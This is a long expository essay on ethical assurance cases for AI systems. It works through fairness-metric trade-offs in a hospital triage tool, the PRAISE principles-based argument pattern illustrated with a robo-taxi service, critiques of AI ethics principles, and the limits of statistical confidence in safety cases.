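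| Positive predictive value parity | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 84% (32 of 38) | 67% (16 of 24) |

The tool is fair by two of these measures and unfair by the other two. One in three flags on group B patients is a false alarm, compared with about one in six for group A. The absence of a flag is also less reassuring in group A, where 8 of 62 unflagged patients (13%) later deteriorated, compared with 4 of 76 (5%) in group B.

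The workbook also lists two measures that apply to individuals. The first is whether the tool treats similar patients similarly, and the second is whether it would have given the same patient the same result if they had belonged to a different group. The team can't assess either from group totals. For the first, it has to define what makes two patients similar, and for the second, it needs a theory of how group membership affects everything else about a patient.

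A better tool would not necessarily remove the conflict between the group measures. If the team reduces the false alarms in group B from eight to three without missing any more deteriorating patients, a flag is right 16 times in 19, or 84%, just as in group A. But the tool then wrongly flags less than 4% of the well patients in B, and still 10% of those in A. If the team instead makes the tool more sensitive for group A, so that it catches 36 of the 40 patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 18 of the 60 who don't, a flag is right 67% of the time in both groups. But well patients in A are then three times as likely as those in B to get a false alarm, and deteriorating patients in A are half as likely to be missed.

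Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this equation, p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of well patients whom the tool flags, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of deteriorating patients whom it misses. The right-hand side is 40/60 × 6/32 × 0.8 for group A and 20/80 × 8/16 × 0.8 for group B, and both equal 0.1. Because the base rates differ, the two results can match only if another term on the right also differs. So if a tool catches some patients and also raises some false alarms, its PPV, FPR and FNR can all be equal across groups only when the base rates are equal.

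Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who do not. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it would also apply to scores given by a panel of doctors.

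Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the cases and found that both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a label with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

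*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, pointing out that the theorems apply to a single output. A tool could give nurses both a calibrated probability and a separate flag with equal error rates. The triage team might well find this useful, but the flag on its own would still be right more often in one group than in the other, and the team would have to explain that difference to anyone who acts on flags.

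### What the warrant has to justify

The evidential claim in the team's chain is still correct, since the tool missed one in five patients in each group. But the team now needs a much fuller warrant that explains why it equalised error rates and accepted the difference in predictive value, and why that choice suits this use of the tool.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure based on how the system will be used. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For a decision to detain someone, equal false positive rates matter because a false positive means holding a person who would not have offended. If a doctor applies one threshold to a clinical score, the score has to be calibrated to be usable.

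Whether the triage tool is more like a screening test or a clinical score depends on what happens after a flag. If a nurse just checks the patient sooner, a false alarm takes a few minutes while a missed patient may die, so equal miss rates are easy to defend. If a flag moves a patient ahead of others for one of the last beds, the team also has to consider who loses the bed to a false alarm. Even when a flag only prompts an earlier check, nurses may notice that flags for group B are less reliable and take them less seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that scores which mean different things in different groups give decision-makers an incentive to treat people differently. Patients in the two groups might then receive different care, even though the tool's error rates were equal in the test.

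The warrant also depends on accurate base rates. If the 40 and 20 reflect real differences in illness, the team has a real conflict to resolve. If the hospital overlooks deterioration in one group, the figures are wrong and so is every measure calculated from them, including the ones that looked fair. The team should find out which is the case before it debates which measure to prefer.

Philosophers disagree about the measures as well. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) questions whether fairness requires calibration. A hospital has to choose its measures before this debate is settled. *AI Fairness in Practice* recommends that a team publish a Fairness Position Statement explaining in plain language which measures it chose and why. If the team leaves the choice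 to a representative group, as Burr and Leslie propose, the group has to see the 84% and the 67% to know what it is agreeing to. The warrant should therefore record what the participants knew and what they decided to give up.

### Judging the evidence

Burr and Leslie borrow their tests of evidence from the law. Evidence is relevant if it gives some reason to accept or reject the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of a theft from a room, where the suspect's fingerprints in the room are relevant but the suspect's favourite colour ordinarily isn't. For the triage tool, a report that it is 90% accurate overall is almost irrelevant to whether it misses more patients in group A, because average accuracy can be high even when there is a large difference between groups.

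Evidence is material if it bears on something in dispute. When both sides accept that a contract was broken, a court does not need proof of it. Likewise, if nobody doubts that the hospital stores its records securely, fifty pages on encryption will only make the rest of the assurance case harder to find.

Even relevant and material evidence may be inadmissible, as hearsay is in court. Burr and Leslie note that people accept anecdotes in conversation that a court would not, but they give no general rule for ethical assurance, and a hospital has no judge to decide what to admit. They say only that the person receiving the case must be able to see the evidence as a reason for the conclusion. Copying the courts too strictly would be a mistake. A nurse's remark that the tool seems fair should count for little in its favour, but if the same nurse says that warnings tend to come late for patients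 who speak little English, the team should investigate, even though this is also an anecdote.

If a reader would need specialist knowledge to see how the evidence supports a claim, Kaas and colleagues want the case to explain the connection in lay terms. Burr and Leslie accept that some claims are too obvious to need evidence, and that a reader who trusts the team may take its word. The second exception is risky because it is quite likely that nobody will ever check a claim that a friendly colleague accepts without asking for a document.

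Finally, there must be enough evidence. Burr and Leslie ask this at three levels: how much a single document adds to a claim, whether all the evidence for that claim is enough, and whether the whole case is enough to support the goal. The triage test adds little to its claim because only 20 patients in group B deteriorated. The tool caught 16 of them, but a 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so the matching figures of 80% could easily be a coincidence. A larger test would help, but the team still would not know how big a difference between groups is acceptable. Safety engineers can use the standard that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, with industry norms to guide them. Burr and Leslie say it isn't clear whether that approach would work for ethics.

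The whole case can also fail because a claim is missing, as the insulin pump argument did when its makers overlooked allergic reactions. If the triage team never made a claim about patients who don't speak English, more evidence about the two districts won't fill that gap.

### Preliminary, interim and operational versions

A team that writes its case only at the end will have forgotten some of its reasons and lost some of its evidence. Burr and Leslie therefore adopt Kelly's idea of an evolving argument, which the team presents in three versions.

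The team can write the preliminary version before the tool is finished. It outlines the main goals and the evidence the team expects to find. For the claim about diagnostic access bias, the team could write that it will compare missed patients across districts, and specify how many patients it will need and what difference it would consider too large.

The team writes the interim version once it knows more about the design. By then the panel has met, so the team can add the minutes, the decision to obtain records from the additional clinic, and its reasons for preferring one measure of fairness to another. It can also correct the outline. For instance, if the panel says that district is a poor guide to who has trouble getting care, the team may have to redefine its groups.

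The operational version adds test results and evidence about how the hospital has put the tool into use. Burr and Leslie make the process a cycle, because the team will have to revise the case after deployment as the evidence and people's expectations change.

The earlier versions remain useful after the team has replaced them. Suppose the team promised in the preliminary version that a flag would be equally reliable in both groups. Testing then showed that it was 84% reliable in one group and 67% in the other, and in the operational version the team mentions only equal error rates. The team may have had a good reason to change its mind, such as learning from nurses that a false alarm causes them very little trouble. It may also have picked the measure that made the tool look fair. A reader who has only the final version can't tell that the measure changed, so the team should keep and date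 all three versions and explain any change of measure next to the earlier results.

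## How can one case show that a system is acceptable overall?

A sound argument that a triage tool advances health equity is not enough to show that the hospital should use it. The tool could treat patients fairly but expose their records, or leave nurses with no practical way to overrule it. Somebody has to weigh these concerns together before the hospital decides.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes PRAISE (from "principles-based ethics assurance"), a template for a case with a very broad top-level goal. The case must show that using a particular system, for a stated purpose and in a stated setting, will be ethically acceptable. Burr and Leslie leave each team to work out with the people affected which claims its case needs, whereas Porter and colleagues fix the main claims in advance and want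 affected people to help fill in the details and check the result. Fixing the main claims makes it harder for a team to skip a subject it would rather avoid. A concern that fits none of them may get lost, though teams are free to adapt the template.

### Reasonable rejection

Porter and colleagues consider the use of a system acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Objections must be reasonable to count, because someone will object to almost any decision. A taxi driver who opposes driverless taxis because he dislikes their colour does not show that their use is unacceptable. A driver's silence is also no evidence that their use is acceptable if he has a good reason to object and nobody has told him about the plan.

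The claim is about use because that gives it the broadest scope. People can misuse a well-designed system, and using a system well doesn't make up for developing it unethically.

The test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We judge whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing people's complaints one at a time. If a rule burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I can't reasonably reject the rule. Many small complaints don't add up to outweigh one serious complaint, which is a major difference from utilitarianism.

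Suppose driverless taxis would save 50,000 passengers £2 a trip and put one driver out of work. On Scanlon's view the savings can't be added together, so no passenger has a complaint as serious as the driver's. But if the new taxis would also spare a pedestrian from a crippling accident, that pedestrian would have a stronger complaint against keeping the old taxis than the driver has against replacing them. Even then, the driver could reasonably reject a launch that gave him nothing, because the city could launch the service and also pay to retrain him, which would leave nobody with as heavy a burden.

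People can also object to the reason a burden falls on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. Someone who loses out under the racist rule has an extra complaint, because their race was treated as a reason for the loss. Similarly, if a driverless taxi is worse at detecting pedestrians with dark skin because its developers used unrepresentative images, those pedestrians can object to the disrespect as well as the danger.

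PRAISE departs from Scanlon's theory by defending a single decision rather than testing general principles, and by comparing groups rather than individuals. Groups are much easier to list than individuals, but a group's average can hide one person's serious complaint. For example, pedestrians as a whole may be safer with quiet electric taxis, while a blind pedestrian who listens for engines is in more danger.

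### The arguments on benefit, harm and autonomy

The pattern has four core principles, which Porter and colleagues adapt from medical ethics: do good (beneficence), do no unjustified harm (non-maleficence), respect human autonomy, and distribute the results justly. The team makes a separate argument for each of the first three and records the findings of each in a table of the groups affected. The justice argument uses all three tables and is the only one that directly supports the top-level goal.

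For the argument on benefit, the team lists who is supposed to gain and how. It classifies each benefit (as financial or environmental, for example), estimates how likely it is, and finds out how much it matters to the people who would gain, perhaps by asking them. The team must also monitor whether the benefit lasts. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The argument on benefit is a useful addition to the ordinary safety case, in which an operator can show that a machine is acceptably safe without showing that anybody needs it.

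The argument on harm works in much the same way. The team identifies each hazard for each group, estimates its likelihood and severity, controls it and monitors it. The table then records the remaining risk. Hazards include anxiety, loss of privacy, lost work and environmental damage, as well as injury. The team also treats discriminatory bias as a hazard, mainly because engineers will find it more practical to manage that way, although the team considers fairness again under justice. Some remaining risk can be justified, just as people may drive to the shops as long as they drive carefully.

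The argument on autonomy covers fewer people, mainly those close to the system and some of the workers who produce it. The team has to show that the system does not unduly restrict these people's control over their own lives. Porter and colleagues divide this control into two kinds.

Rational control means being able to form one's own beliefs and preferences and have them count. The system should not manipulate or misinform people. It should respond to the features of the world that they would want it to. A woman alone in a driverless taxi at night, for example, might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party. People should also be able to give informed consent or opt out.

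Physical control means being able to stop or avoid the system when it goes wrong. This takes time, knowledge and skill as well as a button within reach. Sometimes the system shouldn't hand over control immediately. If a self-driving taxi malfunctions at speed and passes control to a startled passenger, the passenger may be blamed for a crash they had little chance of preventing. It may be better for the taxi to stop safely before handing over control.

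The consent requirement is hard to meet in a public street, because pedestrians can't opt out of meeting the taxis. Porter and colleagues suggest that a trusted and trustworthy regulator could consent on people's behalf. A regulator's permission may well be a good reason to let a service run, but a case should not present it as the pedestrians' own consent.

### Transparency in a supporting role

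Porter and colleagues treat transparency as a supporting principle, because it is valuable only when it helps people to act on the other four. It can also do harm, for example when a company hides an awkward fact in a mass of documents or uses information about its customers against them.

Information about the machine matters, including its outputs and the reasons for them. For example, a taxi in worsening fog might warn a remote operator that it will have to hand over control or make an emergency stop if its sensors get any worse. Information about the people who built the machine matters too. If the taxis repeatedly fail to hand over control at the same junction, investigators will want to know who decided to change the training data and why.

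To judge whether a team has communicated well, Porter and colleagues borrow four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: say enough but not too much, be truthful, be relevant, and be clear. The rules are sensible, but they don't specify how much is enough, and a passenger and an accident investigator will need very different amounts of information.

### A table for a robo-taxi service

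Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary "robo-taxi" service, which carries people from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. No human drives. They list the groups affected and many of the benefits and risks, but they do not fill in the tables. A combined version might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
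| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy | Little influence over how the taxi drives or whom it picks up |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, if the taxis drive better than people do | Injury, and cameras that record them | No way to opt out of sharing the street |
| Residents | Cleaner air | Cameras near their homes, and less affordable transport nearby | Pressure to change their daily habits |
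| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Little say in a change that could end their careers |
| Operator | Revenue | Financial loss, lawsuits, damage to its reputation | Not assessed |
| City | More efficient transport at lower cost | Expense and blame if the service fails | Not assessed |

A full table would also have rows for the manufacturer and for the workers who build and run the service. The last column is empty for the operator and the city because the argument on autonomy concerns individuals. This limit is reasonable, although a city that ends its bus routes could come to depend heavily on one company.

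Each entry is a claim that needs evidence, and some of the evidence will be hard to get. Porter and colleagues regard measurement as the main practical limitation of their pattern. They know of no settled way to measure psychological harm or lost autonomy, and a city may have no record of conditions before the taxis arrived. They advise recording the uncertainty in the tables and taking it into account when judging the result. This is better than inventing a score, but the team must still compare cleaner air with lost jobs without a common unit.

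Risk causes a further difficulty, because philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether to weigh people's complaints by the risk they face beforehand or by the harm that results. If the taxis kill one pedestrian every ten years in a district of 100,000 people, each person faces a yearly risk of about one in a million, which seems a minor complaint, but hardly any complaint could be more serious than that of the person who dies. By including likelihood in their tables, Porter and colleagues lean towards weighing the risk beforehand. This seems right, because weighing only the resulting harm would rule out ordinary taxis too. But a risk rated "tolerable" in the table may still kill somebody.

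### The three steps of the justice argument

The team first looks for combinations of roles that no fair arrangement would contain, an idea Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group should bear risk without any benefit, and any group that bears risk for a minimal benefit should receive compensation. Nobody at risk should have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the team can't remove one of these combinations by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

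The robo-taxi service fails this check for taxi drivers, who could lose their work and gain nothing in return. It needs to offer them something like retraining or a different job. The service passes for pedestrians only if there is good evidence that robo-taxis are safer than the vehicles they replace. Without that evidence, pedestrians bear risk for a benefit that is only hypothetical.

This is the most useful rule in the pattern because a project can clearly fail it, but the result depends on how the team divides people into groups. The project passes for residents because their air gets cleaner. If the residents next to the taxi depot get more traffic and no cleaner air, the project fails if they are a separate group but passes if they are counted with the other residents. A team could therefore avoid failing by keeping its groups broad, so the case should explain why the team chose its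 groups and what the result would be with different ones.

The team also has to decide whom the case should cover. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the miners who dig up the minerals for the vehicles, the workers who label images for the software, and the future generations who will live with the environmental damage. They admit that a narrow scope is tempting because it keeps the work manageable, but warn of "wilful myopia". A wider scope makes the first step much harder to pass, because a company can raise a miner's wages but has no obvious way to compensate people who have not been born yet.

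After removing the bad combinations, the team asks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. A service can do this even if it benefits every group a little. If the taxis have no room for wheelchairs, disabled residents get the cleaner air but not the rides, and the gap between them and everyone else grows. If better-off passengers stop using other forms of transport, people on low incomes may have to travel further to find something they can afford. Porter and colleagues want a distribution that takes such injustices into account, instead of one that treats everybody as if they had started from the same place. They do not specify how much a gap may widen, and the team may again have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

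Finally, a team with mixed expertise meets the affected groups, or representatives they trust, to try to agree on what remains. Porter and colleagues propose a version of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements to fit each other. Burr and Leslie also recommend this method. The participants consider the three tables and repeatedly compare their intuitions about what seems wrong with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts. When these conflict, they propose changes. They finish when nobody has to make a further "unpalatable" compromise to endorse the arrangement.

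In the robo-taxi example, the groups might agree on several conditions. The council would publish air quality measurements and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed level. The operator would guarantee passengers' privacy, and the city would alter the streets for vulnerable pedestrians. Drivers would get retraining or other work.

### Rawls's and Scanlon's protections against the powerful

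An agreement means little if the operator dictates it. Porter and colleagues worry that wealthy, vocal participants will keep rejecting every plan that does not put their interests first. They consider two philosophical remedies.

John Rawls's remedy is the veil of ignorance, in which each participant imagines not knowing who they are. An executive who might turn out to be a taxi driver then has a selfish reason to care about retraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Rawls as combining self-interest with ignorance to represent fairness to everyone.

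In Scanlon's account, people know exactly who they are but have a different motive. They still pursue their own interests, but they also want to justify their conduct to others who have interests of their own. The executive knows that retraining will cost the company money, and accepts this because there is no good way to explain to the drivers why they should get nothing.

Porter and colleagues call both descriptions theoretical fictions, but think Scanlon's is easier to approximate. People in a meeting can't forget which company they work for, but a chair can at least hold them to a shared aim. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on what everyone could accept. The outcome will depend heavily on who is included and who pays the ethicist.

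Even with these safeguards, if discussion ends only when nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise, any participant can block agreement by finding the terms unpalatable. The operator, for example, might object to paying for retraining. Porter and colleagues could answer that this objection is unreasonable and so doesn't count. But then somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable, and that judgement does more to justify the decision than the agreement does.

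Philosophers have raised a similar problem for Scanlon's own theory. The "redundancy" objection is that people must already know some moral facts before they can tell which rejections are reasonable. Suikkanen (2005) tries to answer it in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*. Even if the objection succeeds as a point about theory, the test has some practical value, because it makes a team consider the decision from each group's position and look for the person with the worst complaint. But it doesn't establish how bad it is to lose a career, and two careful teams could reach different verdicts from the same table.

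### When reasonable people still disagree

Reflective equilibrium was first a way to justify beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the ideal result as a set of judgements, principles and theories that we have no inclination to revise further. This description doesn't imply that two people will reach the same set. Szutta (2013), in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część III*, sets out the objection that the method may even deepen moral disagreement, since two people can hold incompatible views and each be in equilibrium.

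Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) investigated this with a computer simulation in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They represented each moral or philosophical case as a string of yes-or-no features and gave each simulated thinker a rule for sorting cases. When a rule clashed with an intuition about a case, the thinker could ignore the intuition, put the case off until later, change the rule, or change how closely a case has to fit the rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every thinker would reach an equilibrium of their own.

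Groups nevertheless found it surprisingly hard to converge on a small number of equilibria. Thinkers could diverge even with extensive help, such as the same starting rules, the same intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts. One reason is that an early choice, such as whether to ignore an intuition or revise a rule, can affect everything after it.

The simulated thinkers never talked to one another, so the result does not directly apply to a meeting about robo-taxis. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that interaction helps real communities reach agreement when they do. This supports bringing the groups together, but it also means that agreement alone is weak evidence that everyone has found good reasons, because people may agree out of flattery, pressure or tiredness as well as through persuasion or new information. The minutes should therefore record what changed people's minds.

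Porter and colleagues give no rule for what to do if the groups fail to agree. Some disagreements are about facts, and a trial can help with those. For example, if residents doubt that the air will get cleaner, the city can commit to stopping if it gets worse, then run a few taxis and measure the air.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. A disabled passenger may value being able to travel alone at night more than almost anything else the city could offer her. A driver in his late fifties may think no retraining course can replace the work he has done for thirty years. Each can understand the other's reasons and want a fair result. Scanlon's comparison works well when one complaint is clearly stronger, but here people could reasonably disagree about which is stronger.

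The city could give every group a veto, which would protect the driver but also favour the existing arrangement, under which the passenger stays at home. The city could instead hold a vote, but then a large group with small gains could outvote a small group with a serious complaint, which Scanlon's test was meant to prevent. Or an elected council could decide after hearing everybody, and give its reasons.

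The third option seems best for a public service, because the council answers to voters and can later reverse its decision. The case could then support only the weaker claim that the council followed a fair procedure, removed the clearly unacceptable combinations, and gave reasons for how it chose between the remaining objections. It could not support the claim that nobody could reasonably reject the decision. The objections should stay in the case next to the council's answer, so that the driver can point to them if the promised retraining turns out to be useless.

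### Munn's objection to AI principles

Some critics think the principles themselves are the problem. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls most published AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He was writing about ethical guidelines in general, but Porter and colleagues reply to him because their own pattern is based on principles.

Munn uses "meaningless" to mean that words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" have no agreed definition, so a company can define them to fit a product it has already designed. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Turning a principle into a product feature does not solve the problem, because designers have to choose between competing principles and between competing versions of the same principle.

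He calls the principles "isolated" because they have little contact with engineers' work or education. He cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018), who told software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. He also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. All the interviewees agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

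The principles are "toothless" because ignoring them carries no penalty. The council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work had no power to stop a project. Munn suspects companies like such arrangements because they improve a company's reputation and delay legislation. He concludes the principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work.

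Porter and colleagues answer that they define their terms, give teams a place to reason about trade-offs, and leave room for the detailed technical work that Munn prefers. They also expect companies to find ethics harder to ignore as frameworks like theirs begin to inform regulation.

Porter and colleagues answer the charge of meaninglessness fairly well. A team that uses PRAISE has to name the groups and state what each one gains and risks, and the rule that "no group may bear only risk" is specific enough to stop a project. Some of the old vagueness remains, because they don't define what makes a constraint on autonomy "undue", and they define an equitable distribution partly as one that treats people fairly. A company can still pick convenient definitions, but it has to write them down where critics can find them.

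There is less evidence on isolation. The experiment with the code of ethics is a reason not to rely on just giving engineers a better document. PRAISE may have a better chance of affecting safety engineers' work because it connects with the hazard analyses and test results they already produce, but an example about an imaginary taxi service can't show whether it does.

The criticism that ethical assurance can't be enforced mostly holds. A forecast that regulators will take ethics more seriously doesn't give anyone the power to enforce it, and the rule against deploying a system with an unacceptable combination of roles binds only a team that chooses to obey it. The University of York suggests that PRAISE could become a "gold standard" because its threshold is so high, but that would mean little unless someone outside the company had the power to say that a project had failed to reach that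 threshold.

Munn's complaint about wasted resources is less convincing when applied to PRAISE. He wants more audits, better documentation of data, and real consultation with the communities that AI harms most, all of which could provide evidence for a PRAISE case. Porter and colleagues quote Munn's description of an economically and socially stratified world when they explain why a team should check for entrenched inequality. But building the case competes with this work for time, and a small team that spent months on its diagram and little time on its data would be wasting resources in the way Munn describes.

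### PRAISE inside the BIG argument

Researchers at York have since made PRAISE part of a larger structure. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for safety cases to be balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means a team should not sacrifice other values, such as fairness and autonomy, for safety without justification. "Grounded" means the team should connect questions specific to AI, such as whether the training data is complete, with established safety practice, such as hazard analysis.

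"Integrated" means that claims about ethics, engineering and society should inform one another. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical danger is that the system will recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers can reduce this danger by penalising the model for such recommendations during training. A reader of the case should be able to trace the clinical claim to that technical decision.

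The structure has separate arguments for ethics, the safety of the whole system, and the AI models inside it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* says the structure is based on three earlier York methods: PRAISE for the ethics argument, SACE for autonomous systems in complex surroundings, and AMLAS for machine-learning components. Habli and colleagues add an argument for general-purpose models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind.

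For the robo-taxi, this would help most with the column on remaining risk. The entry for pedestrians depends on how the whole vehicle behaves, including its brakes, backup systems and any remote operator. It also depends on whether the model that detects pedestrians was trained on images of people like those who live in the district. If a reviewer finds that the images include hardly any wheelchair users, the team can follow the links upwards, change the entry in the table, and check whether the distribution is still fair.

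The larger structure doesn't resolve the problem of disagreement. Habli and colleagues want affected people or their representatives, such as regulators, to understand and accept the trade-offs. A regulator is easier to consult than several thousand residents, but its acceptance doesn't show that the taxi drivers have no reasonable objection. The emphasis also changes, since PRAISE treats safety as one part of ethics, whereas a BIG case is a safety case that contains an ethics argument. A hurried team might treat fairness and autonomy as side effects of its safety measures and forget that they are also reasons to change or abandon the project.

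General-purpose models make the stated setting harder to define. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that these models are already entering safety-critical systems, including conversational assistants in clinics and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it makes them. They warn that developing these models can be more complex than established assurance methods, which rely on a specific context, were designed to handle. A robo-taxi company can describe its five-mile area street by street but may still know very little about how a model that another company trained for almost any purpose will behave there.

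## How much can a finished case prove about what a system will do?

The main criticism of ethical assurance is that no case can predict with certainty how a system will behave or affect people. This is true, but it also applies to safety cases for oil platforms and to every other argument from past evidence to future events. A regulator that demanded certainty could not approve any system. It is harder to say how much uncertainty a good case leaves, and whether a team can responsibly act on the evidence it has.

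### Why a well-supported claim can turn out false

Test results can support a claim about how a system will perform, but they can't guarantee it. Even if the hospital team truthfully reports that its triage tool missed one in five deteriorating patients in the test, the tool might miss half of those who arrive next month. To apply the test result to next month, the team needs a warrant that future patients will generally be like the ones in the test. Better evidence makes exceptions less likely but can't rule them out.

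A system can perform much worse in use than it did in testing. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, described "endemic failures" to make machine learning match its test performance in real-world conditions. He was judging weaker systems than today's, but a more capable model can still be tested on patients who differ from those on the ward.

The patients can also change after the test. Burr and Leslie use the term "model drift" for the loss of performance as conditions come to differ from those in the training data. Suppose the poorer district in the triage example gets a new clinic, and the share of its patients who deteriorate in hospital falls from 40% to 20%. The tool still flags 80% of those who deteriorate and 10% of those who stay well. Out of 100 patients it now flags 16 correctly and 8 wrongly, so 67% of its flags are correct, down from 84%. The model itself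 is the same, and a team that monitored only the share of deteriorating patients it missed would see no change. The link between measurements and outcomes can shift too, for instance if doctors start prescribing a drug that slows the heart, so that a normal pulse is no longer reassuring.

Other effects don't exist until people use the system. Nurses who come to rely on the tool may stop looking in on patients it hasn't flagged, and no test of the model can measure a habit that hasn't formed yet. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what will need changing. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

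Burr and Leslie concentrate on the lack of knowledge, and conclude that developers need some humility about what they can foresee. But they add in a footnote that a developer who released a system with hardly any oversight can't excuse serious harm by calling it an "unforeseeable risk". The other half of Collingridge's dilemma, people's growing dependence on the technology, matters just as much for assurance. If the hospital has cut the staff who used to assess patients by hand, it may be unable to withdraw the tool even when the evidence no longer supports using it.

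Finally, a case can fail even if every prediction in it comes true. Suppose patients' representatives agree that the tool may use patients' postcodes because this makes it more accurate. Ten years later, most people in the city might think it wrong to judge patients by where they live. The error rates would be as the team promised, but the warrant for using postcodes would be gone. Monitoring the model won't reveal this kind of change, so the team has to ask people again.

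### Ten claims at 95%

Even without any change in the world, small doubts add up. Suppose the triage team's top-level goal depends on ten property claims, all of which have to be true, and the team is 95% sure of each one. It might easily suppose that it is about 95% sure of the goal. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all ten are true is

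0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If the claims aren't independent, the answer depends on how the possible errors overlap. Imagine 100 equally likely ways that things could turn out, with each claim false in five of them. All ten claims might be false in the same five, perhaps because they all rely on one dataset and the only danger is that someone corrupted it. Then all ten are true in the other 95. At the opposite extreme, each claim is false in a different five, which leaves only 50 in which every claim is true:

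1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

If a team is 95% sure of each of ten claims, its confidence that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. To be at least 95% sure of all ten whatever the overlap, it would need to be 99.5% sure of each.

Even the joint figure is an upper limit on confidence in the goal, because the ten claims, though necessary, may not be sufficient to establish it. The figure does not account for claims missing from the case, such as the one about allergic reactions to the insulin pump.

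This arithmetic shows the risk in a long case where the team is only fairly sure of each claim, but it is a poor way to score a case because the inputs are mostly guesses. For example, nobody can measure whether the claim "nurses are able to question the tool's advice" deserves 95% confidence.

Several researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve of these methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). The inventors had rarely tested their methods with controlled experiments or historical studies, and had usually offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed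 much more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Suppose, for example, that a method averages a team's confidence across ten hazards. The team is certain that it has controlled nine of them, but has good evidence that it has not controlled the tenth, which can kill. The average is 90%, even though the team knows the system is dangerous. A method that multiplies would avoid this mistake, but it would still need the right inputs and the right assumptions about overlap. Graydon and Holloway's criticism applies to calculated confidence in a whole argument, not to a measured failure rate.

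### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Suppose the team defines a serious failure as giving a low-risk score to a patient who needs emergency treatment within the hour. It runs 300 independent tests and the tool doesn't fail once. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the team can set this chance to 5%:

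(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

A tool that fails seriously 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row about once in twenty attempts. Passing all 300 therefore gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 1% on the rate of serious failure. If a hospital then uses the tool 100,000 times, that result is still compatible with about 1,000 serious failures.

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests haven't shown that. If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a bound of one failure in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 tests. A single failure in the original 300 tests would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

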